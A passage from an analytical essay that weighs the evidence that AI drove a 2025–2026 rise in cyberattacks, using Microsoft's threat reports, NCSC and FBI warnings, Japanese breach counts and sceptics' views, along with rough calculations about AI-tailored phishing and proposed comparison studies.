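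A third possible explanation, that other kinds of incident became rarer, can't account for much of the change. If Microsoft had seen 1,000 incidents in 2025, 70 would have involved phishing. For those same 70 to make up 23% of incidents in 2026, other incidents would have had to fall by three quarters, from 930 to about 234. Better investigation is a more realistic explanation for part of the rise. If investigators solve half of the cases that would once have stayed unsolved, the shares of the known entry methods rise by a combined ten percentage points.

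The number of incidents also matters, and the 2025 table doesn't include it. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 15% and 24% about one time in ten with 100 incidents in each year, but almost never with 1,000.

### How much AI would have to explain

A rough calculation can test whether AI-written emails could have caused the rise in phishing. Phishing went from 7% to 23% of incidents, which means it became about four times as common relative to other incidents. In the 2024 experiment, people clicked on tailored emails 4.5 times as often as on generic ones. If a share f of the phishing that reaches people switches from generic to AI-tailored, and every click is equally likely to lead to an incident, the number of phishing incidents grows by a factor of 1 + 3.5f.

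A fourfold rise then requires f to be about 85%. This is hard to believe, because the largest campaigns Microsoft described in early 2026 used simple templates. If we merge phishing with other social engineering, so that relabelling no longer matters, the combined share rises only from 22% to 30%. That requires f to be about 15%, which is quite plausible.

The calculation assumes that filters stop tailored emails as often as generic ones, which Virtualization Review reports is true of AI-written phishing. The calculation also leaves out phone calls and every improvement in phishing other than the wording. AI could therefore explain the smaller rise, but so could a popular new phishing kit.

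Microsoft has attributed a rise in attacks to AI on thin evidence before. In its 2025 report, it said that identity attacks had grown by 32% in the first half of that year, and that this "may reflect" attackers' use of AI to write convincing lures. But a chart one page earlier shows that more than 97% of identity attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which involve no lure. Even if all the other identity attacks were new and began with an AI-written message, they would explain only about an eighth of the growth.

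### What comparison would isolate AI

Criminals were getting better tools and services before they had capable AI. In the introduction to the 2026 report, Microsoft writes that criminal businesses such as access brokers and ransomware suppliers "have lowered barriers to entry", and that AI is "likely to compound this trend". Comparing attacks in 2025 with attacks in 2026 therefore measures the effects of AI and of these businesses together.

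Researchers could separate them by comparing groups that adopted AI agents with groups that didn't, before and after adoption. The times in this example are invented.

| Attackers | Median time from entry to data theft, 2025 | The same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that adopted agents | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Groups that did not | 40 hours | 20 hours |

The adopters became five times as fast, but the other groups became twice as fast without agents, presumably because of better kits and services that the adopters could use too. If so, the agents would account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

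This comparison could still be misleading. The most skilled groups may adopt agents first, or adopters may pick easier targets. Some groups may use AI without anyone noticing, which would make the gap look too small. Researchers would also have to include failed attacks, because an agent that finishes quickly when it succeeds may fail more often.

Microsoft could run a cleaner test with its own red team. It could randomly choose which testers get an AI agent, give everyone the same stolen account on identical test networks with defenders on duty, and time each attack. This would measure how much agents help skilled professionals, but not how often criminals use them.

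AI companies could provide another kind of evidence. When one closes a criminal group's accounts, investigators could check whether the group slows down, then speeds up again after finding another model. If its pace stayed the same, AI probably wasn't what made it fast.

Without such comparisons, the case for AI as a cause relies on explanations of how AI could help attackers and on individual intrusions. The case is strongest for intrusions like VAPOR PANDA's, where researchers could read the agents' transcripts, and weakest for the yearly totals, since nobody has established how many of the attackers used AI.

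### Whether attackers gain first

Microsoft expects AI to speed up both attack and defence, and which side is ahead seems to depend on the task.

Defenders have made the visible gains so far in finding software flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, an article on the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Martin (2026) reports that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. The British government tested frontier models on its own networks in a four-week pilot, then extended the project to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. Martin also reports that experts hadn't yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

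Attackers have the advantage in acting on what they find. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker loses little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital whose defensive agent crashes one of its own may lose access to patient records. Its managers therefore have good reason to test the agent for months and restrict what it can do.

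The delay that this argument explains should shrink as defensive agents become more reliable. The NCSC's review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency adds that defenders will need investment and discipline to benefit from this. Its position is compatible with Microsoft's, since Chismon describes the near future and the review describes what defenders could achieve later.

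Automated defence has also worked within minutes before. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, an attacker began encrypting a global shipping company's files in February 2025. The company's protections disrupted the attack 14 minutes after first detecting it, and stopped the encryption 68 seconds after the encryption started. That would have been fast enough for a three-hour intrusion, if the software had recognised it. But Microsoft chose this case as a success story, and one success can't show how often such protection works.

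The claim that attackers benefit from AI before defenders do is reasonable for organisations that patch slowly and respond to attacks manually. It is much less reasonable for large software makers, because they already use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own products.

### What Microsoft has to gain

Microsoft sells security products, AI and much of the software that attackers break into. Each business gives it a reason to prefer a particular account of the threat.

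Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when customers are worried. Its launch post for the 2025 edition said that older security measures "are no longer enough" and called for modern defences that use AI. Coker reports that the 2026 edition similarly says defenders must invest in AI-based defences. Cox announced the new report on a website whose menu lists security products, their prices and a free trial. Microsoft has also reused its incident-response data from 2025 in a marketing document that links to product pages.

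Microsoft has mixed incentives as a seller of AI. A frightening account of attackers using AI makes defensive AI look essential, but it could also damage the technology's reputation and invite regulation.

Microsoft sells software, so it benefits if readers blame clever attackers or slow customers. Organisations do take too long to install patches, but every patch corrects a mistake in a supplier's product. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, spread the blame more widely when he said that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". Martin reports that the British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Microsoft would have a lot at stake in that decision.

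There are good reasons to doubt this suspicion. Microsoft's data are unusually broad, and the company published findings that weaken its sales pitch. For example, it notes in its cheat sheet that AI-orchestrated attacks are low in volume and use familiar methods. On weaknesses in identity systems, its red team wrote, "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI." The team blamed accounts with too much standing access, which customers can often reduce without buying anything.

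Microsoft's forecasts have also held up fairly well. In the 2025 edition, it predicted that over the following year attackers would use malware that could spread and gain privileges without human help. It also expected more attacks through trusted suppliers, and named cloud backups among the targets. JadePuffer fits the first prediction, at least for the steps between break-in and ransom note. The attack through ConnectWise's backup service fits the second, and came almost exactly a year after the forecast. But Microsoft gave no numbers, so even a small increase would have made these predictions look right.

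### What governments have observed

The NCSC provides the most useful outside check because it sells no security software. On 24 November, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had incidents in which attackers used agent frameworks designed for security testing. The agency named ARTEX as the main framework and listed five others. It attributed the rise partly to cheap, capable open models and the illegal resale of access to commercial ones.

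The agency's findings on attackers' methods match Microsoft's. It wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no new capability, and that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But its outlook is more pessimistic, with Horne warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

The NCSC's review and its statement on attacks came out three weeks apart. The review reported no matching rise in exploitation, while the statement said attacks had risen markedly. The difference probably reflects timing rather than a change of view. The review, which includes NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to 31 August, and the increase began in September.

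A "marked rise" describes an increase without giving a count. Some of the increase may come from better recognition, because ARTEX is noisy and defenders learned in October what its traffic looks like. The NCSC isn't entirely independent of the security industry either. According to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The NCSC also has its own plans to support, including £130 million for two AI projects to find vulnerabilities and block attacks.

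Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives an actual count from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times as high. But such a count can jump when one break-in at a shared supplier forces hundreds of customers to file separate reports, and a breach report doesn't establish that the attacker used AI.

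American warnings cover the same months. Martin reports that the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX, which was also reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. On 5 December, the bureau added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

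Microsoft's reporting year ended in June, but most of the outside evidence concerns September onwards. That evidence therefore supports the warning as a forecast much better than it supports claims about the year the report covers. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities overlaps with that year and rose by two thirds, but Google also sells AI and security products.

Laboratory tests have continued to show AI getting better at hacking. On 1 December, the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though its designers hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems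 to the internet.

### What the sceptics dispute

The best-known critics each reject one part of the warning, but few deny that AI helps attackers. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative questioned whether the large number of newly found flaws had led to more attacks. McBroom of Unit 42 disputed that AI-written malware behaves differently once it runs, and Aaron Walton of Expel objected to calling JadePuffer fully autonomous. McBroom's point is strong for individual programs but has little bearing on agents that break in with stolen passwords and ordinary tools.

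Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 argued that the damage is the same whether or not the attacker uses AI. That holds for a company cleaning up after a break-in, but whether attackers use AI matters more to a company deciding how quickly it needs to respond.
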